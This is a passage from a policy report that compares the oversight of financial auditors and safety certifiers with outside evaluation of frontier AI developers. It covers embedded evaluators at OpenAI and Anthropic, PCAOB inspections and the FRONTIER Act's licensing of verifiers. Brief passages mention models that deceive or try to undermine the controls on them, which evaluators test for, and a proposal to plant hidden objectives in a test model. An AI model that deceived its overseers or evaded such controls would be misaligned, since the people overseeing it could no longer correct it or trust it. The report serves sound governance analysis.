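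| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, but without customer data, legally privileged material and, ordinarily, details of model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety case documents |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Information in agreed categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
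| What the evaluator can tell readers | The access it had, and whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. One limit is that Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A financial auditor would also look for better evidence than one employee's word, but would not need the client's permission to use what the employee said.

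Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about the terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms ban results about internal models, which is a serious restriction because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased. However, the unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee, bypassing OpenAI's managers, much as an accountant can go to a company's audit committee.

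METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will produce findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be very useful for safety, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, an accounting firm could not audit client systems that it had helped to build.

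OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles for outside assessors the company listed in September include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because a published flaw helps attackers until somebody fixes it. A delay is harder to justify when the finding is that a model is unsafe to release, because readers need to know that before the release. Financial auditors have an advantage here, because a listed company can't properly file its annual accounts without the auditor's report.

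### Money and the next invitation

Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays only for computing power, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer evaluators' funding to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether they could use their own funds for some of the embedded work.

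Refusing a fee removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, because it still needs access to developers' models. An evaluator that specialises in frontier models has perhaps half a dozen companies to study, and each can decide whether to invite it back. Without access, it has no report to publish, less to show its donors and less to attract talented people. The need for access can therefore influence an AI evaluator much as a fee influences an accountant. A developer can also apply this pressure without dismissing the evaluator, by answering questions slowly or narrowing the next assignment.

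This is the critics' main theme. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026), published in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*, questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026) had already answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for accountants.

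Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom American supervisors station inside the largest banks. The two are more alike in access than in authority, because a bank's examiners are there by law and the bank cannot remove them. Andersen's auditors also worked in their client's building, and that did not make them harder to influence. METR differs from Andersen in some important ways. It sells Anthropic no consulting, and it publishes its reasoning at length, so other experts can judge whether it has been too lenient.

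Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on how much access assessors get. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it leaves OpenAI to decide whether to expand access.

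Evaluators have started to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document its terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about family and friends, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his example, a founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation group with money from their father's charity, and then gets a job offer from her while he is evaluating her company.

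Accountants closed several of these gaps long ago with rules on relatives' shareholdings and on job negotiations during an audit. An AI standard could copy these rules fairly easily, and Illinois's new law also restricts auditors' financial interests. Evaluators' dependence on future access is harder to remove, because no accounting rule deals with it directly. A listed company must have an auditor, and investors will ask questions if it cannot keep one. Until a law requires evaluations, an AI developer can stop inviting evaluators. It could at least promise in the contract to announce when it ends or narrows an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator publish its own account of why, as departing auditors do.

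Governments could do more by paying for evaluators or guaranteeing their access. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how they could do this, including rules on evaluators' funding and independence.

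## Who licenses, inspects and sues auditors

An independent auditor can still do careless work, and people who read only the final report can't easily tell. Accountants therefore answer to several bodies that can stop, correct or punish bad audits. Safety certifiers have a looser version of this system, and a bill in Congress would create another version for AI.

### Five checks on an accountant

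Suppose the bicycle maker's auditor skips the stock count and misses an $8 million overstatement.

In the United States, an accountant needs a state licence to audit, which requires passing an exam and gaining experience. A firm must also register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. Professional standards define what counts as bad work. For example, the PCAOB's inventory standard generally requires auditors to observe the physical count, so nobody has to argue about whether a careful accountant would have attended.

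PCAOB inspectors might discover the omission before any investor loses money. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. The PCAOB and the SEC can also fine auditors or ban them from auditing listed companies. In 2024 the PCAOB imposed its largest fine up to then, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm, where staff had cheated on training exams.

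Lawsuits can cost auditors much more. In 2019 PwC paid $335 million to settle a claim over its audits of Colonial Bank, which had collapsed after a fraud. The agency that took over the failed bank needed to show only that PwC had been negligent. An investor who sues over a company's ordinary annual report usually has to show that the auditor knew the accounts were false or was reckless.

### Three faulty audits out of 64

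The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, mostly of accounts for 2024. Inspectors picked 48 based on risk and 12 at random. A special team chose the other four to study particular topics, such as audit work that Deloitte had sent to offshore centres. The inspectors reviewed only part of each audit, most often the part on revenue.

In three audits, Deloitte did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The PCAOB lists such cases in Part I.A of its reports and does not name the companies.

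- At a consumer goods company, Deloitte tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices behind some of the revenue. It had relied on those controls to justify a smaller sample, so the sample was too small.
- At a materials company, it used the company's own report on customer discounts without checking the report's accuracy, although it had identified a risk of fraud in revenue. It also had no reasonable basis for its assumptions about how many customers would fail to pay.
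- At a financial company, it did not test controls over the contract dates that helped determine when the company recorded revenue.

The inspection did not show that any of the three opinions was wrong. A Part I.A deficiency means the auditor did too little work to support the opinion, but the accounts may still be correct. Inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

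The result is weak evidence about the firm's uninspected audits. Three out of 64 is about 5%, but the inspectors favoured risky audits, so that figure does not estimate the rate for the whole firm. None of the 12 randomly selected audits had a Part I.A deficiency, but with a sample that small, up to 22% of the firm's audits could have one, at 95% confidence.

Deloitte also told the inspectors about 110 cases in one year in which it or its staff may have broken the independence rules. Of these, 34 involved an investment in an audit client. Deloitte reported that none of the 110 had impaired the lead auditor's objectivity. The PCAOB did not evaluate the reasons for the cases and warned against using such counts to compare firms, since a firm that looks harder may find more cases.

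The PCAOB keeps any criticism of a firm's quality control secret if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but a company choosing an auditor can't see which firms had problems and fixed them.

Inspectors can be deceived too. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and staff went back over some of the files. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC over this and over cheating on training exams. Factories deceive safety auditors in a similar way when they know the date of a visit.

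### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The largest firms' results improved sharply in the 2025 inspections, as Flook reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026).

| Firm | Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PwC | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Smaller firms generally do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives a 2024 rate of 39% across all inspected firms, and Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports an average of about 50% for eight mid-sized firms.

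Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement in the Big Four's inspection results. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds of random variation producing the latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. Either the auditors improved, or the inspectors changed what they looked for or how strictly they judged it.

The PCAOB changed a great deal in that time. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the proposal out of that year's budget law. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned on 22 July 2025. BriefGlance's *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025* reports that PCAOB and SEC enforcement against auditors fell by a third that year, and that 98% of the PCAOB's penalties came before she left. Demetrios Logothetis now chairs the PCAOB, which has a mostly reconstituted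 board and inspection programme, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

There is also evidence that the auditors improved. The Big Four's rate had already fallen in 2024, under Williams. At Deloitte, the inspectors reviewed about as many audits in 2025 as in 2024 and picked the same number for risk, so the firm's better result didn't come simply from inspectors choosing fewer risky audits. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable over time. The Center for Audit Quality represents audit firms and so has reason to be optimistic. Its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) treats the drop as meaningful progress but adds that inspections are not a full assessment of a firm.

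Although the new board is cutting back elsewhere, Logothetis wants a permanent programme for inspecting brokerage firms' auditors by early 2027 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). Inspectors found fault with 66% of audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

### Accreditation of safety certifiers

A company that certifies factories usually answers to an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany. If the certifier audits management systems, the accreditor judges it against the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires competent auditors, enough time for each audit, a way of handling complaints and protection against conflicts of interest. For example, a certifier may not certify a management system it recently helped design.

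Accreditors visit the certifier's office, read some of its client files and accompany its auditors on a few visits. Most of this checks procedure. An accreditor can check in an afternoon whether an auditor has the required training, but to find out whether a certified factory is safe, it would have to repeat the audit at about the same cost. Serious accidents are also too rare to show which certifiers are good. Accompanying an auditor does let the accreditor see real work, though the auditor will probably take more care than usual that day.

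RINA, the firm that certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi weeks before the fire, was accredited to do so. Its accreditor could have confirmed that RINA had a sound procedure for supervising subcontractors without learning that the factory's windows had bars.

PCAOB inspections have a similar weakness, because inspectors read the auditor's files, not the company's books. But the PCAOB can compel audit firms to cooperate, and it fines them and publishes their deficiencies under the firm's name. Accreditors can suspend a certifier, but they generally keep detailed findings confidential, and certifiers pay for their own assessments.

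### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Notified bodies are the outside reviewers of high-risk products, such as breast implants, under the EU's CE marking system. Most are private companies that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French implant manufacturer, used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company separate from TÜV SÜD. In March 2010 French officials inspected PIP's factory and found it had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder admitted that his staff hid the evidence beforehand. A French court convicted him of fraud.

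TÜV Rheinland had reviewed PIP's design documents and quality system. It argued that the law did not require it to test the implants and that PIP had deceived it. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that unannounced visits, or a look at delivery notes and invoices, would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. The second check, comparing purchases with production, is routine in accounting.

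In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a product might not comply. Schmitt lost in Germany. In another case in 2020, Germany's highest civil court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

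The rules had left so much of the checking to the notified body that the courts had to decide afterwards how much patients could expect. Stricter EU rules now require notified bodies to visit manufacturers of medical devices without warning at least once every five years and to test samples of the products.

### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The most detailed American plan for overseeing AI auditors is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July. It separates compliance from adequacy and treats auditors who check compliance differently from those who check adequacy.

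| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What auditors check | Whether the developer followed its own frontier AI framework | The same, and also whether its framework, management and safeguards are adequate |
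| Who checks | A third party with relevant expertise | The same, plus a licensed independent verification organisation |
| How often | Every year | Every year for compliance; at least every six months for adequacy |

Both kinds of audit would apply only to a developer that meets both financial thresholds and has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would be exempt from both, though it would still have to report serious incidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would be in charge and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

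The bill's compliance audit resembles a financial audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. But the bill doesn't require auditors to be licensed or inspected, so nobody would regularly check the quality of their work.

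Unlike most AI standards, the bill supplies a criterion for the adequacy assessment. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an unusual test for a safety audit. A model with a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000 people, an average of 100 deaths a year, would pass if its help with medical research were expected to save 1,000. The people at risk might not be the ones who benefit, and auditors have no established method for measuring the benefits.

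Each assessment follows a timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any faults.
3. The verifier has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends the Under Secretary a summary with the verifier's opinion.

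If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The assessments also cover models that a developer uses only internally. A developer that refuses access or skips an assessment faces fines of up to $1 million a day.

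The developer still chooses its verifier and pays it, and the bill doesn't require it to change verifiers after some years.

### Getting and losing a licence

To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will follow up on faults, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary must find that the verifier is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. Expert panels would advise on these decisions. Taken literally, the "adequate to ensure" test is stricter than anything accountants face, since no state requires an accountant's methods to ensure correct accounts as a condition of a licence.

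The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that misdescribed its plan, seriously departed from it, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. An accountant could lose a licence for similar reasons.

A verifier also loses its licence if a model it has verified fails to reach the acceptable level, a ground that accountants would find unfamiliar. The exception is when the verifier can show that it identified the fault in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the model failed because the developer did not make that fix.

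Suppose a verifier reports that a filter misses too many requests for help with biological weapons and recommends a second filter. If the developer ignores the advice and the model proves unsafe, the verifier keeps its licence. It would lose the licence if it had missed the weakness, even if it had followed its approved plan exactly.

### The bill in Congress

This shorter bill followed a 269-page discussion draft by only seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Nat Purser of AVERI, the institute behind the proposal for frontier AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases carried, but she wanted further changes. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

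Progress in the House then slowed. LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, lists the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July as the latest action. In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI systems, as Kelley reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). But by 17 September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

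If the proposal became law, it would stop states from imposing their own new catastrophic-risk audit duties on developers. It would probably also displace the audits that Illinois plans to require from 2028.

### Judging verifiers by results

The PCAOB judges accountants mainly by their process. It criticised Deloitte over three audits even though none of the opinions had proved wrong. It would usually not punish an accountant who followed the standards but was fooled by an excellent forgery. The FRONTIER Act would judge a verifier both by its process and by whether its verdict was right.

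Judging verifiers by results is clearly attractive after PIP. TÜV Rheinland could argue that it had done what the rules required, but that argument would not save a verifier's licence under the bill. The threat of losing its licence would also encourage a verifier to look for hazards that no standard mentions, which matters in a field where methods go out of date within months.

Disasters are so rare that a clean record does little to distinguish a careful verifier from a careless one. Suppose a careful verifier approves only models with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year, while a careless one approves models with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each is responsible for four models for five years. The careless verifier has a 98% chance of a clean record, and the careful one has a 99.8% chance. If the market has nine careful verifiers and one careless one, the first catastrophe is almost as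 likely to involve one of the nine as the careless one.

The threat of revocation is also a weak financial deterrent. Suppose a verifier's business is worth $10 million, and doing worse work would save it $500,000 a year but raise the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Its expected loss from revocation would rise by only $9,000 a year.

The bill's wording partly answers this question. The rule applies when a model fails to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation, so the Under Secretary would not have to wait for a catastrophe. A break-in, a leaked technique for getting past filters, or a second verifier's tests might be enough to show that failure. The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, much as the independent engineers in Gujarat measured the same chimneys again. But then one group of experts would be judging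 another's estimate of a small risk, and a verifier could reasonably object to its licence depending on which group was right.

A regulator could test verifiers more directly by planting 20 weaknesses in a test model, such as a hidden objective or a broken permission check, and counting how many each verifier finds. Finding 18 would be better evidence of a verifier's skill than five years without a disaster among its clients. The test would be less informative about how well verifiers find weaknesses that nobody has thought to plant.

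The exception for verifiers that flag a fault could lead a verifier worried about its licence to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a fix for each. A report with 200 recommendations protects the verifier but makes it harder for the developer, or an official, to find the few that matter. Requiring verifiers to rank their findings would help.

### Four ways to oversee AI auditors

An AI version of the PCAOB would register auditors, set standards, inspect samples of their work and punish those who did it badly. It could catch a poor assessment before an accident happened. Its inspectors would still need agreed standards to judge the work against, and AI has few. The upheaval at the PCAOB in 2025 also shows that political leaders can change such a body faster than auditors can adjust how they work.

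Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that American brokers must join and fund. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines them, under the supervision of the SEC. A similar body for frontier AI could pay enough to hire people away from AI companies and could update its rules quickly. But it might have only half a dozen large members, each paying a substantial part of its budget, so one member could dominate it more easily than a single firm could dominate FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members.

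Governments could also do the most sensitive tests themselves. Stein and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), compared audit systems in nine settings and recommended that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They thought private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and tests from outside the model. A government laboratory can use classified knowledge about weapons and does not depend on a developer's fees. But Stein and colleagues thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, and governments pay much less than AI companies do.

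The FRONTIER Act relies on competing private verifiers. Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed it as the most complete federal framework of its kind. Competition gives verifiers a reason to develop better and cheaper tests, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient verifier. Before 2008, officially recognised credit-rating agencies competed for fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, and they gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A competitive market therefore still needs a regulator that inspects verifiers and can tell good ones from lenient ones.

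These designs can be combined. A government laboratory could run the weapons tests, private verifiers could examine how the company is managed, and a body like the PCAOB could inspect the verifiers' work.

### Too few verifiers to punish

All of these designs need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. Most of the experts have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. A strict independence test would exclude many of them, but loosening it would let people audit companies they have ties to.

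The FRONTIER Act allows a licensed verifier to subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules. An accounting firm could therefore hold the licence and hire a small laboratory for the technical tests, but the firm would remain responsible for them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are.

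The bill also delays the duty to get an adequacy assessment until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take on a client, which avoids requiring assessments that nobody can perform. But if no verifier ever passes the licensing test, the duty never begins. Once one verifier qualifies, every existing very large developer has a year to hire a verifier, even if no others have entered the market.

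A shortage of auditors also weakens discipline. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, only four large firms were left to audit the biggest companies. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise to reform instead of seeking a conviction that might have destroyed the firm. If America had only two licensed AI verifiers, an official deciding whether to revoke one's licence would face the same problem. Mandatory revocation leaves the official less discretion, but someone would still have to judge whether a model had failed, and the consequences of revocation could influence that judgment.

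### Who may sue a verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, people harmed in an AI catastrophe could hardly ever sue the licensed verifier that had approved the model. They could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that had followed its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be found to have committed such misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue even over a deliberate falsehood. The bill forbids verifiers to make knowing misstatements, but it sets fines only for developers, so the main penalty for a verifier would be losing its licence.

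A practical argument for the protection is that, without it, good evaluators might stay out of the market. The bill defines a catastrophe by the same casualties and damage as California's law. A verifier with $10 million could pay only a tiny part of such claims, and insurers might refuse to cover the rest. A $1 billion lawsuit would be no greater threat to that verifier than a $10 million one, because either could bankrupt it.

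But $10 million is far more than the verifier would lose under full immunity, leaving aside its licence. Lawsuits also bring out facts that regulators may miss, because courts can order both sides to hand over internal emails. Schmitt lost her case against TÜV Rheinland, but the case made Europe's highest court state what a notified body had to do.

A cap on damages would keep part of the pressure that the risk of being sued puts on auditors. German law caps an auditor's liability to a listed client at €16 million for ordinary negligence, but sets no cap for intentional wrongdoing. A similar cap for AI verifiers could match the insurance they can buy.

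Protecting developers from lawsuits is a separate and more contentious idea. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed a legal defence for developers whose models had a certificate from an approved private body. Supporters of such safe harbours expect more companies to accept outside checks in return for the protection. Opponents fear that a developer would look for the easiest certificate and use it in court against people its model had harmed. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such defence, so a developer could still be sued despite a favourable assessment, although the verifier that wrote the assessment would be almost entirely protected.

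## Audit reports and the accountability of management

Licences and lawsuits give an auditor reasons to be careful. The audit report can give the company's managers reasons to be careful too, but only if someone who can act on a bad result reads it. Investors, lenders and stock exchanges read a financial auditor's report, while a safety auditor's findings may never leave the company.

### Four opinions on a set of accounts

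A financial auditor who finds the accounts fair gives an unqualified, or clean, opinion. If the company won't correct a material error, or the auditor can't get enough evidence, the opinion depends on whether the problem is pervasive, meaning that it undermines the accounts as a whole.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | At the bicycle maker | What it could mean at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
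| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The company corrects its $8 million inventory error before the auditor signs | The developer followed its safety framework in all material respects |
| Qualified | A material problem affects only part of the accounts | The company refuses, so the accounts are fair except for inventory | The developer followed its framework, except that it released one model without a required biology test |
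| Adverse | Errors are material and pervasive | The company leaves out a subsidiary that owes most of its debts | The developer regularly released models before finishing the tests |
| Disclaimer | Evidence is missing and the effect could be pervasive | Managers won't let the auditor contact the banks | The developer won't show the auditor its internal models |

Investors in listed American companies almost always see a clean opinion on the accounts, because the SEC generally doesn't accept annual reports with any other kind. If the bicycle maker refuses to correct its inventory figure, it can't properly file its report. Most managers give way before that happens. An auditor therefore has the most influence in the weeks before signing, and the public sees little of it.

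Even when the accounts are correct and the auditor gives a clean opinion, the report includes a going-concern paragraph if the auditor has substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for about another year. Under many loan agreements, this paragraph counts as a breach, so the lender can demand immediate repayment from a company that is already short of cash. Auditors know that the warning may hasten the company's failure. Most companies that receive one survive the following year, and many that go bankrupt never received one.

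Since 2019, auditors of large listed companies have also had to describe any critical audit matters, the parts of the audit that needed especially difficult judgment. At the bicycle maker, the auditor might explain how it tested the managers' estimate of unsellable stock. The opinion on internal controls is separate, so a company can get a clean opinion on its accounts and an adverse one on its controls.

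### Super Micro loses its auditor

In October 2024, EY resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, before finishing the company's yearly audit. EY wrote that it could no longer rely on what the managers and the audit committee told it, and that it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Super Micro's shares fell by about a third on the day the company announced the resignation.

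Super Micro had already missed the deadline for its annual report. Nasdaq can remove companies that don't file, and had suspended trading in Super Micro's shares for that reason in 2018. This time it gave the company until 25 February 2025. A special committee investigated and found no misconduct by the managers, but recommended hiring a new chief financial officer. BDO, the new auditor, approved the accounts on the day of the deadline and gave an adverse opinion on the company's controls.

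EY never gave an opinion on those accounts, but its refusal to continue still had consequences. Nasdaq required a complete annual report, which needed an auditor's signature, and shareholders could sell or sue. Bank loan agreements also usually require audited accounts by a certain date, often with a clean opinion. If the borrower misses the date, the bank can waive the breach for a fee, demand more security or call in the loan.

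An AI developer whose safety evaluator resigned today would not face comparable consequences. Its customers might worry, but it would keep its loans and continue selling its models unless its contracts required the evaluation. A bank or a large customer could add that requirement without a new law.

### The chief executive's signature

Enron's former chief executives, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, said they had not known of any fraud. A jury convicted both in 2006, more than four years after the company collapsed. The head of a large company can often claim ignorance, sometimes truthfully, because subordinates may learn not to report bad news.

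Section 302 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act makes the claim harder to sustain. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign each quarterly and annual report. They certify that:

- they have read the report and know of no material falsehood or omission in it;
- the accounts fairly present the company's finances;
- they are responsible for controls that bring important information to them, and have evaluated those controls;
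- they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls.

Section 906 requires a separate certificate and sets criminal penalties for certifying falsely. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive acted wilfully, the limits are 20 years and $5 million.

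An executive who has certified the controls can't easily argue later that gathering the information was someone else's job. Because they have to sign, many chief executives first ask the heads of divisions to sign similar certificates, and those managers ask the same of their staff. Someone who knows about the $8 million of missing bicycles then has to report it or sign something false.

But prosecutors still have to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and all five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. An Alabama judge later held him liable for the fraud in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

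The Sarbanes-Oxley Act includes a remedy that applies even if executives didn't know the accounts were false. Under section 304, if misconduct leads a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and the chief financial officer return bonuses they received in the 12 months after the company first published the false figures. The SEC used this power against Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, though it didn't accuse him of taking part in the company's fraud. He agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million. Stock exchanges now also require listed companies to recover excess bonuses from executives after a correction, whoever was at fault.

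California lawmakers tried something similar for AI. Their bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Such a signature is useful only if the statement can be proved false. An executive could certify that the company had tested the version it released, had told the auditor about every large training run, and had passed on every serious control failure that staff reported. The statement about training runs would be especially valuable, because an auditor with deep access to one model may not learn of another. An executive asked to certify that a model "is safe" would probably refuse, or would sign a statement too heavily hedged for anyone to hold the company to it.

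### After a bad safety audit

At a chemical plant, the auditors give the employer a list of faults, and the employer sets dates for fixing them. If the plant has a certificate, the certifier usually allows a few months to correct a major nonconformity. After that it can suspend the certificate, typically for up to six months, and then withdraw it. The plant can keep running without a certificate, but its managers will care most about losing it if a large customer buys only from certified suppliers.

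Auditors can't order a plant to shut down, and government officials' power to do so varies widely. OSHA normally has to ask a federal court to stop work that puts employees in imminent danger. Federal mine inspectors can order miners out themselves, and British safety inspectors can prohibit dangerous work on the spot. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after the second crash and after most other countries had acted. An auditor who finds something urgent therefore needs to know which official to call. The FRONTIER Act would give AI auditors such an official by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

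Managers seldom go to prison for unsafe work. If an American employer wilfully breaks an OSHA rule and a worker dies, the maximum sentence for a first offence is six months, compared with 20 years for wilfully certifying false accounts. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship, chief executive of the company that owned the mine, served a year in prison for conspiring to break safety rules. The same jury acquitted him of deceiving investors about the company's safety record, for which he could have received a far longer sentence.

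Food law makes it easier to convict managers. In 2011, melons from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused a listeria outbreak that killed 33 people. The two brothers who owned the farm pleaded guilty to introducing contaminated food into interstate commerce. Prosecutors did not need to show that the brothers knew about the bacteria, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1975 that managers with the power to prevent such a violation can be guilty without knowing of it. The brothers received five years' probation, including six months' home detention. A light penalty for an offense that is easy to prove may influence managers more than a 20-year sentence that prosecutors can rarely obtain.

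### Publication and candour

An operator may tell an auditor that the night shift skips its gas tests, but she may keep quiet if she expects her words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Managers who worry that an inspector could demand an internal audit's list of faults can avoid trouble by never doing the audit. OSHA responded in 2000 with a policy that its inspectors would not routinely ask for voluntary self-audits at the start of an inspection.

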